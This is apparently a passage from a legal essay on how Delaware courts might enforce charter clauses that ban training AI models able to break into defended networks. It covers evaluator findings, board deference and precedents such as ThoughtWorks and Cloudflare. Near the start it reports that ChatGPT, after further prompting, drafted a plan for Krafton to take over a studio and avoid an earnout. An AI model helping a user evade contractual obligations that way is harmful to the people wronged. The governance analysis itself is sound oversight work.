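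By 2025 Krafton's forecasts showed that the studio's next game, *Subnautica 2*, could cost it up to $242 million under the agreement. Its chief executive, Changhan Kim, asked ChatGPT how to avoid paying. ChatGPT's first answer was that the earnout would be difficult to cancel. After further prompting, it produced a plan for a task force that would either renegotiate the deal or take control of the studio. Krafton followed the plan. It blocked the game's release by locking down the publishing rights and dismissed the studio's three leaders.

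The contract allowed Krafton to dismiss the studio's three leaders for an "intentional act of … dishonesty". Krafton argued that two of them had secretly given up their duties and that all three had downloaded company files. The court read the phrase to require an aim to deceive. The leaders had disclosed their changed roles, kept the files confidential and returned them on request, so their conduct did not meet that standard. The court also refused to let Krafton rely on explanations that were missing from its dismissal notices. In March 2026 it reinstated the studio's chief executive and extended the time for earning the payment, but left questions about money for a second phase of the case.

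No expert in game development could have changed that result. Krafton's plans and messages showed why it had acted, and its later justifications didn't match them. An AI developer's staff probably use AI systems at least as freely as Kim did. If an engineer asked the company's own model how to describe a worrying result from a hacking test to the board, the conversation might become an exhibit. It would be better evidence of what the engineer believed than of what the model could do, particularly if the model had written the most quotable sentences.

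### The fake accounts on Twitter

In 2022 the court nearly had to decide a technical question for which no regulator had set a standard. Musk had agreed to buy Twitter for $44 billion and then tried to withdraw, claiming, among other things, that the company had understated the number of fake accounts. Twitter had told investors that false or spam accounts made up less than 5% of the daily users to whom it could show advertising. It had also warned that this estimate required judgment and that the true figure could be higher.

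Twitter's staff estimated the share of fake accounts by examining a sample by hand. Musk's lawyers used software that scores accounts on how automated they look, and reported a much higher share. Twitter objected that the software had rated Musk's own account as a likely bot earlier that year. The two sides were also counting different things, because many automated accounts are legitimate and many fake ones are run by people. At a hearing in September 2022, Twitter's lawyer disclosed that two firms working for Musk had estimated the share at 5.3% and 11%.

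Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick had to decide how much data Musk's experts could see. She called his requests absurdly broad because they sought so much information about so many accounts. She ordered Twitter to provide a narrower set, including the roughly 9,000 accounts its reviewers had examined for one quarter's estimate. In a dispute over an AI model, a judge could likewise start with the test runs behind the company's own conclusion, so that the stockholder's expert can check how the company graded them.

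Before the October trial, Musk agreed to complete the purchase, so the court never made a finding. Even if the court had agreed with him about the number of fake accounts, he might not have been released from the deal, because he would also have had to show that the error had serious consequences for Twitter's business or that Twitter had deceived him. No outside authority could tell the parties whether a particular account was fake, and the estimates depended on definitions and sampling. Measurements of AI capability have the same weakness, and a trial in this dispute would have been the most direct test of how a Chancery judge handles it.

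### What usually decided the cases

| Decision | Main question for the judge | Evidence that seems to have counted most | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akorn (2018) | How unreliable was the drug data, and how costly? | Audits by staff and consultants, which experts then confirmed | Buyer |
| Channel (2019) | Would falsified records ruin the device's prospects? | The FDA's acceptance of the repair plan | Seller |
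| Johnson & Johnson (2024) | How hard had the buyer tried? | The buyer's own records | Former owners, with a smaller award after appeal |
| Alexion (2024) | Did the early results meet the criteria, and how hard had the buyer tried? | The results themselves and the buyer's plans | Former owners |
| Krafton (2026) | Were the dismissals justified? | The buyer's plans and messages | Former owners, in the first phase |

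Five decisions are too few to establish a rule, and the lawyers' published accounts of them often come from the winning side. Internal documents also come out ahead in the count because the judge in the J&J and Krafton cases was deciding what a company had done and why, and internal messages are naturally the best evidence of that. The count is less useful for a bare-fact clause, because a stockholder enforcing one doesn't have to prove why the company did anything.

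In disputes that required a finding about the product itself, the court relied more on measurements and inspections. Akorn's auditors had tested the laboratory systems and found that employees could change records without leaving a trace. In Alexion, the evidence included clinical results. In a charter case, the equivalent would be the logs of hacking tests that engineers ran before the dispute. An engineer's message predicting that the model "will own any network we point it at" would be weaker evidence, because people who build AI systems sometimes exaggerate.

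Internal records may also become less candid. Akorn's auditors wrote for colleagues who were supposed to fix the problems. Once a charter makes a positive hacking result a reason to stop training, the people who write about such results will know that a court may read them. Some will write cautiously, and a few may avoid running the test. (The FDA requires drug companies to keep complete records, so Akorn's staff had less freedom to leave things out.)

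### What AI disputes lack

Regulators' rules helped the judges in these cases. The FDA had rules on what counts as reliable data, so Laster did not have to invent a standard for Akorn's laboratories. Those rules also required the company to prove that its data was sound, which is why poor records were so damaging. An AI company that kept poor logs would not be breaking any comparable rule. The stockholder would still have to prove that the model could break into a network, and missing logs would make that harder unless the judge penalised the company for losing them.

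The judges were also trying to predict the FDA's decisions. Akorn could not sell a drug if the FDA withdrew its approval, and Channel's device was worth little without clearance. Once the FDA had accepted Channel's plan, Bouchard did not need to judge the device's chemistry or engineering himself. Under a bare-fact clause, however, nobody's approval determines whether a model can break into a network. AISI can publish what a model did on its practice networks, but it has no power to declare that the model has the capability for the purposes of a charter.

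Courts have similar help in accounting disputes. When buyers and sellers argue about a company's earnings, they usually start from published accounting rules and often send the numbers to an accountant. Krafton's revenue target was easy to apply because businesses agree on how to count revenue. AI evaluators have no such agreement, even on how to count a run in which the model cheated.

But settled rules mattered less in *Akorn* than this comparison suggests. The FDA's standards helped to show that the data was unreliable, but they did not determine how many drugs would need new tests, how long the repairs would take or how large a loss was material. Laster answered those questions by comparing the assumptions behind two estimates, considering which witnesses had relevant experience, and making a rough judgment. Judges do much the same when they value private companies in appraisal cases.

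Judges can also refuse to make a finding when the evidence is too thin. In *Frontier Oil v. Holly* (2005), the oil company Frontier had agreed to acquire another, Holly. Holly argued that a threatened pollution lawsuit would do Frontier serious and lasting harm. The court, in a decision Laster later quoted in *Akorn*, required some showing of a basis "in law and in fact" for the predicted harm. It accepted that factual and expert testimony could, in the right case, let a court judge how likely an outcome was, but Holly had not offered enough evidence. A stockholder who relied on general warnings about advanced AI, without tests of the disputed model, would probably fail for the same reason.

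Laster's rough estimate was good enough because the evidence was far from borderline. Akorn's figure of $44 million was not credible, and any loss of about $800 million or more would probably have led him to the same result. A judge could be just as confident about a model that repeatedly took over realistic networks while a security team watched. Three successes in ten attempts on a lightly defended network would be much harder to judge, because a small change in the definition of "defended" could reverse the finding.

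## How much weight would the directors' own conclusion carry?

In *Akorn* and *Channel*, the judges decided for themselves what the evidence showed about a product. An AI company would argue that a charter case is different if its directors have already studied the model and concluded that it lacks the forbidden capability. Under a bare-fact clause, a judge would probably treat their conclusion as one more piece of evidence. Under a board clause, it would usually end the case, unless the stockholder proved that the directors were dishonest or, perhaps, that they had relied on very poor tests. To seek similar protection under a bare-fact clause, the company would have to rely on a few decisions about charters that require a company to buy back its own stock.

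### A business decision or a broken promise

The company would first invoke the business judgment rule, under which courts presume that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. A stockholder who can't rebut the presumption loses, even if the judge would have made a different choice. The rule exists because stockholders elect directors to take risks, and boards would become timid if courts reviewed every decision that turned out badly.

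In a recent example, *Rostov v. Alcon Research*, investors fought over whether Aurion Biotech, a cell therapy developer, should go public. According to Reed Smith's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses 700 Million Derivative Suit*, an independent committee of directors voted unanimously in February 2025 to postpone the offering, and a co-founder later sued. A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Breach of Fiduciary Duty Claims* reports that the court dismissed all his claims, partly because he had not alleged facts about each director that suggested bad faith.

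An AI company would likewise argue that its directors have to weigh uncertain test results and decide how far to trust them, with help from staff who know the model better than any outsider will. It would say that a judge who overruled them after a short trial would be substituting her judgment for theirs on a subject she had only just learned.

The stockholder would reply that the charter took this decision away from the directors. Section 141(a) of the General Corporation Law gives the board the power to manage the company "except as may be otherwise provided" in the statute or the charter. In *Waggoner v. Laster* (1990), the Delaware Supreme Court refused to recognise extra voting rights that a board had attached to new preferred shares, because the charter had not authorised the directors to grant them. The court did not consider whether the directors thought the shares were a good idea.

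The stockholder could add that courts normally decide for themselves whether a condition in a contract has occurred. In *Akorn*, Fresenius could not have terminated the merger agreement just because its directors honestly believed the drug data was unreliable.

The stockholder has the stronger argument, because the business judgment rule protects directors accused of breaching their duties, and here the stockholder claims that the company breached its charter. Directors who acted carefully and loyally but were wrong about the model would not owe damages, but the company would still be in breach. The rule would fully protect a board that stopped training a harmless model, because the charter doesn't require the company to train any model.

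### The duty to buy back stock in ThoughtWorks

The company's best precedent involves ThoughtWorks, a software consultancy in Chicago. In April 2000, just after the dot-com boom peaked, a group of investment funds paid $26.6 million for its preferred stock. Both sides expected ThoughtWorks to go public within a year or two. In case it didn't, the charter allowed the funds, after five years, to make the company redeem (buy back) their shares for cash "out of any funds legally available therefor". The charter did not define that phrase or name anyone to decide how much money it covered.

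The public offering never happened. By 2005 ThoughtWorks owed about $43 million, and the largest loan anyone proposed was $20 million.

The first lawsuit concerned a different part of the same clause. The charter excluded money that the board had "designated" as necessary for working capital in the fiscal year of the redemption. In July 2005 the directors decided that the company needed more working capital than all the cash it had, so they paid nothing. ThoughtWorks then asked the Court of Chancery to confirm that it could set money aside every year. The court held in 2006 that the exclusion covered only fiscal 2005. Although the charter expressly left the designation to the directors, the judge determined what the words meant and when the power ended.

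After that ruling the directors met each quarter with lawyers and financial advisers to work out how much they could pay. They first paid $500,000, and over sixteen quarters they paid a total of $4.1 million. They did not always follow their advisers. In March 2010 the consulting firm AlixPartners estimated that the company had between $1 million and $3 million in available cash, but the directors paid nothing because they had learned that a large customer was falling behind on its bills and that customers were taking longer to pay.

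The funds sued for the whole amount, which had grown to more than $64 million. They lost, and the reasoning is what an AI company would cite. Laster (2010), in *SV Investment Partners, LLC v. ThoughtWorks, Inc.*, accepted that the charter had turned an optional power to redeem shares into "a mandatory obligation". But he held that when directors have deliberated about how much money is legally available, a court does not work out the figure afresh. The challenger has to prove one of three things: that the board acted in bad faith, that it relied on unreliable methods and data, or that its answer was so far off the mark as to amount to actual or constructive fraud. (Constructive fraud is conduct that the law treats as fraud without proof of an intent to deceive.)

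### Why the stockholders' expert failed

The funds relied on one expert, Laura Stamm, who used three standard methods to value the company at between $68 million and $137 million. Their lawyers had told her to treat that value as the funds legally available. Laster called her opinion "defensible as a theoretical exercise" and gave it no weight on the question he had to decide.

Stamm had not considered how much ThoughtWorks could pay and still stay in business. Her valuation depended on forecasts, and she had not asked whether the company could meet them after paying out tens of millions of dollars. She also could not suggest where it would find the money. ThoughtWorks had approached seventy possible lenders, and the best offer would have provided about $23 million for redemptions, but only if every holder accepted it as full payment. Laster thought this offer was the most credible evidence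 of the maximum the company could pay.

Her testimony also did not help the judge decide whether the directors had acted in bad faith, used poor data or reached an absurd answer, the only grounds on which the funds could win.

The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the following year. Justice Ridgely (2011), in *SV Investment Partners, LLC v. ThoughtWorks, Inc.*, repeated the three grounds for overturning a board's decision, but the justices did not settle what the charter meant. As Richards, Layton & Finger's *SV Investment Partners, LLC v. ThoughtWorks, Inc* (2012) explains, they assumed that the funds' definition was right and held that the funds had still failed to prove their case. The funds' complaint that the board was following incorrect legal advice therefore could not help them.

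An AI expert could make Stamm's mistake. Suppose a court applied the same test to a capability trigger, and the stockholder's expert testified that the model could probably break into a defended network. She might be right, and the stockholder could still lose. She would need to examine what the directors knew, show that the tests they relied on could not have detected the capability, and explain what competent testers would have done. The directors' best answer would be evidence like the seventy lenders, such as several outside teams that had tried and failed to make the model break in.

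### TradingScreen and the limits of deference

Laster applied the test again in *Continental Investors Fund LLC v. TradingScreen Inc.* (2021). TradingScreen sold software for trading securities, and its charter also required it to buy back preferred stock. Investors demanded redemption in 2013, but the company paid only part of what it owed them. Continental, one of the investors, claimed about $6 million in interest for the delay.

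A committee of directors had set the first payment with a simple calculation. The company's cash was forecast to fall to $27.2 million at its lowest point, and the committee decided that the company needed $20 million to reassure its trading partners. That left $7.2 million for redemptions.

Continental objected that the $20 million came from managers and that the outside financial advisers had not checked it independently. Laster found nothing suspicious in that. The company had recently held between $32 million and $50 million in cash, and its chief executive had wanted to keep $30 million. The lead investor had estimated in an internal presentation that $15 million was necessary, which was close enough to suggest that the committee's method was sound. An AI company could use this reasoning to defend directors who accepted its engineers' test results, especially if some outside measurement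 supported those results.

The evidence in Continental also included an awkward email, in which one committee member warned that if the company paid employees in stock instead of cash, "We lose the argument that we have used to justify retention of cash". Laster read this as a wish to stay consistent with a decision the committee had already made on a consultant's advice.

Continental did win on one point, because the directors' judgment no longer excused the company once it plainly had enough money that it could legally use to buy back all of Continental's shares. The company had at least $6.45 million available by July 7, 2020, but it did not pay until August 27. Laster held that it owed interest at the charter's penalty rate of 13% for those seven weeks.

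### Would a judge defer under a bare-fact clause?

Like a bare-fact clause, the phrase "funds legally available" in the ThoughtWorks charter described a state of affairs without mentioning the board, yet the courts deferred to the board's view of what funds were legally available. A company with a bare-fact clause could argue that directors must likewise judge whether an AI system "can, without human assistance, break into a defended corporate network".

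The reasons behind the redemption cases mostly don't apply to a ban on training. Redeeming stock takes out money that the company's creditors may need. Section 160 of the General Corporation Law forbids a redemption that would impair the company's capital, and Delaware judges have recognised since at least 1914 that a company may not buy its own shares if doing so would endanger its ability to pay its debts. Directors who negligently approve an unlawful redemption can be personally liable, so they need some freedom to be careful. No similar body of law punishes directors for obeying a ban on training.

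Laster stressed in *TradingScreen* that redemption cases are special. In an ordinary contract, a party has to prove any excuse it claims for not performing. He explained that stockholders with redemption rights are in a weaker position because they bought equity and are trying to become creditors. A stockholder enforcing a capability trigger wants no money from the company, so he is not trying to be paid ahead of anyone.

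In a redemption case, deference to the directors protects creditors, who are not in court. Founders adopt a capability trigger to protect outsiders too, in this case the people whose networks a model might attack, but deferring to directors who wanted to keep training would weaken that protection.

The company's strongest remaining argument is that assessing a model takes judgment, as forecasting cash does, because somebody has to choose the tests, decide how much effort to put into them and interpret the results. That is true, but the TradingScreen committee was predicting how much cash a business would need over the next two years, which depended partly on the directors' own plans. What a model can do today does not depend on their plans. Rival experts can also check a test result by using the same model to attack the replica network again, whereas nobody can check a cash forecast by running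 the company through the same two years with less cash.

The founders' choice of a bare-fact clause is another reason a judge would probably decide the fact for herself. Founders who wanted the directors to decide could have written a board clause. If courts deferred to the board under both clauses, the choice between them would have little effect. No Delaware court has faced the question, so founders could remove the doubt by adding a sentence that directs the court to decide without deferring to the board.

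The directors' conclusion would still be admissible, but it might add little. Few directors will have used the model to attack a network. Their view will usually rest on staff reports, and the judge can read those reports and hear from the people who wrote them. The conclusion would count for more if the board had acted against the company's commercial interest, for instance by pausing one model after bad results and clearing another after good results on the same tests.

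### What a board clause changes

A board clause writes the directors' decision into the charter, so the judge would certainly give it some deference. She would still interpret the charter's words, as the court did in the 2006 ThoughtWorks case. If the directors had cleared a model because they thought "defended corporate network" meant only a bank's network, and the judge disagreed, they would have answered the wrong question. She would probably send the decision back to them instead of making it herself. The mistake might not matter if she thought their tests would also have cleared the model under the correct reading.

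On the facts, the three grounds from *ThoughtWorks* are the natural starting point.

| Ground for challenge | What it might look like in a dispute over hacking |
|---|---|
| Bad faith | The directors believe the model can break in, but vote that it can't so that training will continue |
| Unreliable methods and data | They rely on five attempts with a standard prompt after the head of security has told them the test is too weak |
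| A conclusion so far off the mark as to amount to fraud | They clear a model that has repeatedly taken over realistic networks while security staff tried to stop it |

The company would say that even this is too strict, because the clause requires only that the directors decide "in good faith". *DV Realty v. Policemen's Annuity* (2013) supports that argument. A partnership agreement there let investors remove the managing partner if they determined in good faith that removal was necessary. The Delaware Supreme Court asked whether their decision was so far beyond reasonable judgment that only bad faith could explain it, not whether they had met reasonable commercial standards. A judge who followed *DV Realty* might treat weak tests only as a sign of dishonesty, not as a separate ground for the stockholder to win. Founders who want the board to use competent tests should write "reasonably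 and in good faith" or describe the tests it must consider.

The definition of bad faith needs some adjustment as well. Delaware judges usually find it when directors act for a purpose other than advancing the company's interests, consciously ignore their responsibilities or intend to break the law. By that definition, directors who lied about a model to keep the company ahead of its rivals might claim to have been serving the company. The stockholder would answer that under the board clause the directors must determine a fact in good faith, so they have to believe what they determine. It would be no defence that the lie was profitable. (The claim would be harder still to make at a company like OpenAI, whose charter tells directors to ignore stockholders' financial interests on safety issues.)

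If the board honestly finds that the model has the capability, the ban applies, and a different stockholder may sue to let training continue. That stockholder would face the same tests and would find the directors' cautious decision very hard to challenge.

### When directors rely on experts

Directors of an AI company will nearly always depend on others to tell them what a model can do. Section 141(e) of the General Corporation Law protects a director who relies in good faith on the company's records, or on reports from its officers, employees, board committees and outside experts. To rely on an expert, the director must reasonably believe that the subject is within the expert's competence, and the company must have chosen the expert with reasonable care.

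The protection covers the directors but not the corporation. Under a bare-fact clause, a company whose model had the forbidden capability could not defend itself by showing that its directors had believed a careful report to the contrary. The report might still persuade the judge that the model lacked the capability, but only on its strength as evidence.

Under a board clause, the same report is close to a complete defense. A director who read it, asked questions and believed it has determined the matter in good faith, even if the report was wrong. The stockholder would have to attack the directors' reliance on it. In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), a case about a severance payment at Disney, the Delaware Supreme Court listed ways to do this, such as showing that the directors didn't in fact rely on the expert, that they had no good reason to think the subject was within her field, or that they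 were at fault for choosing her carelessly. A specialist in biological weapons, for example, would be a poor authority on breaking into computer networks, even if she had years of experience testing AI models.

To be protected, the directors must also rely on something that qualifies as a report. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, the board approved a merger after a 20-minute oral presentation by a chief executive who was poorly informed about the agreement. The court held that section 141(e) did not cover the presentation. An AI company's directors would get about as little protection from a head of research who told them in a few minutes that the new model was "fine on cyber" without having read the test results.

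Directors may also reject expert advice, as the ThoughtWorks board did when it paid nothing. Its specific reason was that its advisers' estimate had not reflected the late payments. Suppose the safety team concludes that a model can break into networks and the directors disagree. They would be in a strong position if an outside tester had found that the team's practice network was badly configured. If the only new information was that stopping would cost $2 billion, a judge might well infer that they had not changed their minds about the model.

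### What can destroy good faith

In October 2026 Laster found that a committee of three Cloudflare directors had probably not acted in good faith, even though it had lawyers, bankers and hundreds of pages of minutes. Cloudflare provides security and other services for websites. Its co-founders, Matthew Prince and Michelle Zatlyn, controlled it through shares with ten votes each, but their voting power had fallen from a peak of 60% to 50.3%. The board formed the committee, which approved a new share structure that would let the founders sell stock without losing much control.

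The committee met eighteen times over six months, but National Law Review reports that its bankers' notes referred to a need to "figure out the narrative" and secure "gets" for the founders. After Prince said he "loved" one structure, the committee pursued only that one. When one member used an AI chatbot to research founder control, they asked only about the benefits. The committee then hired Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, a professor it knew favoured such structures. When a proposal fell short of what Prince wanted, he sent angry late-night texts and threatened to resign.

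Committee members, the founders and allied directors also discussed the matter on Signal, a messaging app, with settings that deleted some messages after a day, although they had been warned that a lawsuit was likely. Defence witnesses denied discussing anything of substance there, but the chats had titles such as "CF Special Committee". One title was a picture of a bus, which Laster took to mean that everyone should get on board.

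The stockholders won a preliminary injunction, which blocks the plan until the case is decided. They had to show only a reasonable probability of proving that the committee acted to appease the founders instead of advancing the company's interests (Rutz, 2026, *Del. Blocks Cloudflare Founder Control Recapitalization*). Laster has made no final finding of bad faith. He also did not disqualify the directors for being close to Prince, although one had attended his wedding and spent a Thanksgiving with him. A stockholder challenging a finding about an AI model would likewise do better with evidence of how the directors decided than with evidence of their friendships.

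The same judge had excused the awkward email in *TradingScreen*, and the difference seems to be timing. The TradingScreen committee had already decided on cash bonuses, on a consultant's recommendation, when a member wrote about the argument they would lose. At Cloudflare, the desired story came early and seems to have guided the research. If an AI company's directors settled on a launch date, asked staff to "build the case" that the model was below the threshold, and then hired an evaluator known for doubting that AI could hack, a judge would have good reason to doubt that they ever considered the question in the charter.

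Deleted messages would be especially damaging under a board clause, because directors' private chats may be the best evidence of what they honestly believed. In May 2026 Laster penalised Vince McMahon and other senior figures at World Wrestling Entertainment for losing Signal messages in a lawsuit over a merger. *Court of Chancery Imposes Sanctions for Spoliation of Signal Messages*, by Tosch Hoggatt, Goudiss and colleagues, reports that McMahon and the others destroyed the messages at least recklessly, after receiving notices to keep them. Laster presumed a narrow set of facts against them and raised the standard of proof they had to meet. Richards, Layton & Finger's *From Signal to ChatGPT* (2026) explains that sending a notice was not enough, because each person had to turn off automatic deletion.

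Cloudflare has appealed. On November 3 the Court of Chancery sent two questions to the Delaware Supreme Court (Mayer Brown, *Cloudflare*, 2026). One is whether the "Disney standard", the usual test of directors' good faith, still applies under section 144, the statute on conflicted deals that Delaware rewrote in 2025. The other is whether courts should judge directors' good faith collectively or individually. The ruling has also drawn public criticism, such as *Cloudflare's appeal won't fix what's broken in Delaware's Chancery Court* (Tian, 2026), but Sonnenfeld, who co-wrote that article, was the expert the committee had hired.

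The appeal concerns a statute that wouldn't govern a capability trigger, unless perhaps the founders had a personal stake in the decision. The court's reasoning could still affect a board clause. Suppose four of seven directors honestly believed that a model was below the threshold, and the other three voted that way to please the founder. A judge who assessed each director separately might uphold the finding, while one who assessed the board as a whole might not, particularly if those three had controlled what the other four were shown.

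### A board that never asks

Under the board clause in the invented charter, the ban never begins if the directors never consider whether the model has the capability, so the company can keep training. The stockholder could argue that the charter implies a duty to decide. After the Johnson & Johnson ruling, however, a judge might answer that the founders could easily have required a finding before every training run.

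He might sue the directors instead for failing to oversee the company. Lawyers call this a *Caremark* claim, after a 1996 Chancery decision about a health-care company whose employees had allegedly paid doctors for referrals. Directors are liable if they made no effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks to the board, or if they set one up and consciously ignored it. The standard is demanding because it requires bad faith, not just carelessness. But in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a claim proceed against the directors of an ice cream maker after a deadly listeria outbreak. The complaint alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety, the company's most important risk.

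Whether that reasoning covers AI is unsettled. Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026) wrote on May 14 that no Delaware court had yet decided a *Caremark* claim about the oversight of AI risk. Such claims do proceed in other fields. *Catching Up With Delaware's Chancery Court* (Rutz, 2026) reports that in January the Court of Chancery allowed one about sexual misconduct to go forward.

A stockholder could compare the hacking ability of an AI developer's models to food safety at an ice cream maker. The directors would answer that *Caremark* mainly concerns breaking the law, and that judges have been unwilling to extend it to business risks that turn out badly. In 2009 the Court of Chancery rejected such a claim over Citigroup's losses on subprime mortgages. A capability trigger would help the stockholder, because a board that deliberately avoided learning about a danger named in its charter would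 struggle to call that danger an ordinary business risk.

Even a successful oversight claim would not establish that the model had the capability, because the court would decide what the directors knew and what they chose not to find out. It would normally award damages to the company. A stockholder who wanted the training to stop might find the evidence more useful, such as a warning from the security team that never reached the board's agenda.

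## If the charter names an outside evaluator, is its finding final?

An outside evaluator's finding about what a model can do would probably be final for both the company and a stockholder who sued, even if the judge would have weighed the evidence differently. But the judge would not have to accept the evaluator's interpretation of the charter, because Delaware judges decide questions of law for themselves. Founders might try to avoid this by making the evaluator an arbitrator, but section 115 of the General Corporation Law prevents a charter from forcing stockholders to arbitrate a claim that the company has violated the charter.

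### Experts and arbitrators

When one company buys another, the contract often lets an independent accountant settle disputes over the final price. Most Delaware court opinions about outside decision-makers concern these accountants. The judges ask whether the parties chose an expert determination, in which a specialist decides a limited question of fact, or an arbitration, in which the decision-maker can resolve the whole dispute.

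| | Expert determination | Arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | A specific question in the specialist's field | All issues of fact and law, and the remedy |
| Procedure | Informal, and the specialist may investigate alone | Each side presents its case, usually under set rules |
| Who decides what evidence counts | Usually the court, by reading the contract | Usually the arbitrator |
| Review in court | Afresh on law, but very limited on facts | Very limited on both |

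An expert can work less formally than an arbitrator. In a case the US Supreme Court decided in 1910, Omaha had agreed to buy a waterworks at whatever price a panel of engineers set, and the panel examined the owner's books without inviting the city. That would have been misconduct in an arbitration, but the Court let the price stand because the engineers were there to use their own knowledge and could inform themselves as they saw fit. By the same reasoning, an AI evaluator could test a model in its own laboratory without lawyers from either side present.

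Laster (2018), in *Penton Business Media Holdings, LLC v. Informa PLC*, applied the distinction to a modern contract. After Informa bought the Penton media business, the two sides disagreed about whether $40 million of tax deductions belonged to the period before or after the sale. The seller would receive about $600,000 if they belonged to the earlier period and roughly $16 million if they belonged to the later one. The contract sent the dispute to the accounting firm Ernst & Young, acting "as an accounting expert only and not as an arbitrator".

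The seller wanted the firm to look at term sheets from the negotiations, and argued that the firm could decide for itself what to read. An arbitrator could have made that decision. Laster held that the court had to decide what an expert could read, and that the contract excluded the term sheets. He also concluded that an expert with a narrow task can't interpret the contract unless the contract gives it that power.

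The parties in *Penton* made their choice explicit. When a contract is less clear, Delaware judges look mainly at how much authority it gives the decision-maker. This is called the authority test. A committee of the New York City Bar Association proposed it in 2013, and the Delaware Supreme Court adopted it in 2023.

### Calling the evaluator an arbitrator

A contract's label for the decision-maker carries some weight, but not much. In *Driven v. Jimenez*, which Vice Chancellor Will decided in March 2026, a $103 million purchase agreement provided that an accountant "shall act as an arbitrator" in calculating parts of the price. According to Pierson Ferdinand's *Calling Your Accountant An “Arbitrator” Doesn’t Make It So* (2026), Will treated the accountant as an expert anyway, because the accountant had authority over only three accounting disputes.

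Neither side had raised the point, but the Court of Chancery's power under Delaware's arbitration statute didn't apply to an expert's decision, and Will found no other basis for hearing the suit. She dismissed it, leaving the buyer free to move it to the Superior Court. A stockholder enforcing a capability trigger should not have this problem, because section 111 lets the Court of Chancery hear suits over charters whether or not an outsider has made a finding.

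Laster (2026), in *Georgia Security Solutions, LLC v. NewCBN, LLC*, also looked past the label. That case, like a dispute over a capability trigger, depended on whether a measurement had passed a threshold. The seller of a video monitoring business would receive up to $6 million more if the business's recurring revenue exceeded $2.6 million. The buyer reported $2,436,639. After seeing documents on a sample of eleven customer accounts, the seller claimed that the buyer had left out at least $215,000, enough to put the total just over the threshold. The seller also accused the buyer of wrecking the business by sidelining its founder.

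The contract sent disputes over the payment to an accountant, whose decision was "deemed to be an arbitration award". Laster still found that it called for an expert determination rather than an arbitration, because the parties had picked an accounting firm, adopted no arbitration rules, provided for no hearing, and limited the accountant to a figure between the parties' own two figures. The accountant could therefore calculate the revenue and apply accounting rules to it, but the court had to decide which months counted and whether the buyer had broken its promises about running the business. Laster then rejected the seller's argument for a longer period.

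A February 2026 ruling by the Delaware Supreme Court seems at first to point the other way. Stillfront had bought Kixeye, an online games company, for $90 million, and agreed to pay up to $30 million more if a measure of Kixeye's 2019 earnings passed $15 million. Stillfront calculated the figure at about $6.7 million and paid nothing extra. Fortis, representing the sellers, alleged that Stillfront had slashed Kixeye's marketing in bad faith. The Court of Chancery sent the whole dispute to BDO, an accounting firm, including the question of bad faith, which judges usually decide themselves. The BDO accountant found insufficient evidence of bad faith.

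The Supreme Court affirmed in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Stillfront Midco AB*, but Traynor (2026) explained that Fortis's lawyers had told the lower court that the clause provided for arbitration, and he held them to that. He also noted that a federal appeals court had read a "remarkably similar" clause as providing for expert determination. *Stillfront* is therefore weak authority for letting an outside evaluator rule on legal questions.

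### What the Evaluator would decide

The evaluator clause in the invented charter would almost certainly call for an expert determination, because it puts one question to a specialist, provides no hearing or procedural rules, and gives the Evaluator no power to order a halt. If a judge divided the issues as Laster did in *Georgia Security*, the result might look like this.

| Issue | Who would probably decide |
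|---|---|
| Did the model break into the test network? | The Evaluator |
| Which prompts, tools and budget should the test use? | The Evaluator, within any limits in the charter |
| Did the network have enough defences? | The Evaluator, applying the court's reading of "defended" |
| Does "any model" cover several models working together? | The court |
| Does a finding about one version cover a later one? | The court, with the Evaluator's evidence on what changed |
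| Did the company give the Evaluator proper access? | The court |

Deciding which version of the model the finding covers could easily cause the most trouble, because developers save many versions during training and keep changing the latest. The Evaluator can record which saved file it tested, but whether its finding covers the model the company is training now depends partly on what the charter means by "model", which is a legal question.

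In *AIU v. Lexes* (2003), appraisers had put a binding figure on a policyholder's loss, and the insurer complained that they had included items the policy excluded. The insurer did not dispute their valuation, but the Delaware Supreme Court held that a judge must decide whether the appraisers had stayed within their task. The case supports letting a court decide the same question about the Evaluator. An AI company could accept every test result and still argue that the Evaluator had tested the wrong model.

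Disputes over access would also go to the judge, because an expert has no power to compel anyone. BDO, acting as an arbitrator in *Stillfront*, granted Fortis's broad request for documents, and Stillfront produced more than 10,000 pages. But in *Georgia Security*, the buyer refused to hand over emails and the seller had to sue for them. If the company refused to give an Evaluator the model's logs, the Evaluator would be in the seller's position, and might need a stockholder to bring the suit.

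The charter should therefore spell out the Evaluator's right to the model, its logs and its training history. The buyer in *Georgia Security* argued that the court should read the seller's information right as narrowly as judges had read stockholders' inspection rights under section 220. Laster refused because section 220 reflects the legislature's balance between stockholders and directors, while the seller had bargained for its right in a contract. An Evaluator could rely on the same reasoning. It would be less convincing from stockholders who wanted the logs for themselves, since section 220 governs stockholders' inspection rights.

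The company might also try to influence the Evaluator by sending it a lawyer's memorandum arguing that the practice network wasn't "defended". In *Paul v. Rockpoint Group, LLC* (2024), a dispute over one man's share of the proceeds from certain transactions, the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled that an appraiser could not consider Rockpoint's legal arguments and affidavits, and ordered them removed from the appraisal. Founders who want the Evaluator to hear from both sides should limit submissions to technical evidence.

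### Who interprets "can" and "defended"

The Evaluator has to interpret some of the charter's words to do its work, and Delaware judges accept this for terms closely tied to an expert's task, especially terms from the expert's own field. Security specialists are better placed than a judge to decide whether a network with outdated software and no monitoring is "defended" in the ordinary professional sense. But they have no special insight into whether "can" covers a model that succeeds once in fifty attempts, or whether the founders would have accepted a replica network.

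In April 2026 the Delaware Superior Court drew a similar line in a dispute over payments for a business. Mondaq's *Calculation or interpretation* identifies the case as *Second Run v. 1WorldSync*. The parties had agreed to let an accounting firm resolve disputes over the calculation, but they disagreed about what the contract's definition of a revenue measure meant. The judge ruled, in an opinion published by the Delaware Courts, that the firm had no authority to interpret that definition.

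Founders could try to avoid this by giving the Evaluator the power to interpret the charter as well as test the model. *Terrell v. Kiromic*, a stock option case that returned to the Delaware Supreme Court in 2025, suggests how well that would work. Jason Terrell, a former director of a biotechnology company, believed he held options on about a million shares at 50 cents or less, plus options on 14,285 more shares at about $6.65. The company said he had cancelled the earlier options by signing for the last grant. A clause in the agreement sent any dispute about its interpretation to a committee of the company's board, whose answer would be "final and binding".

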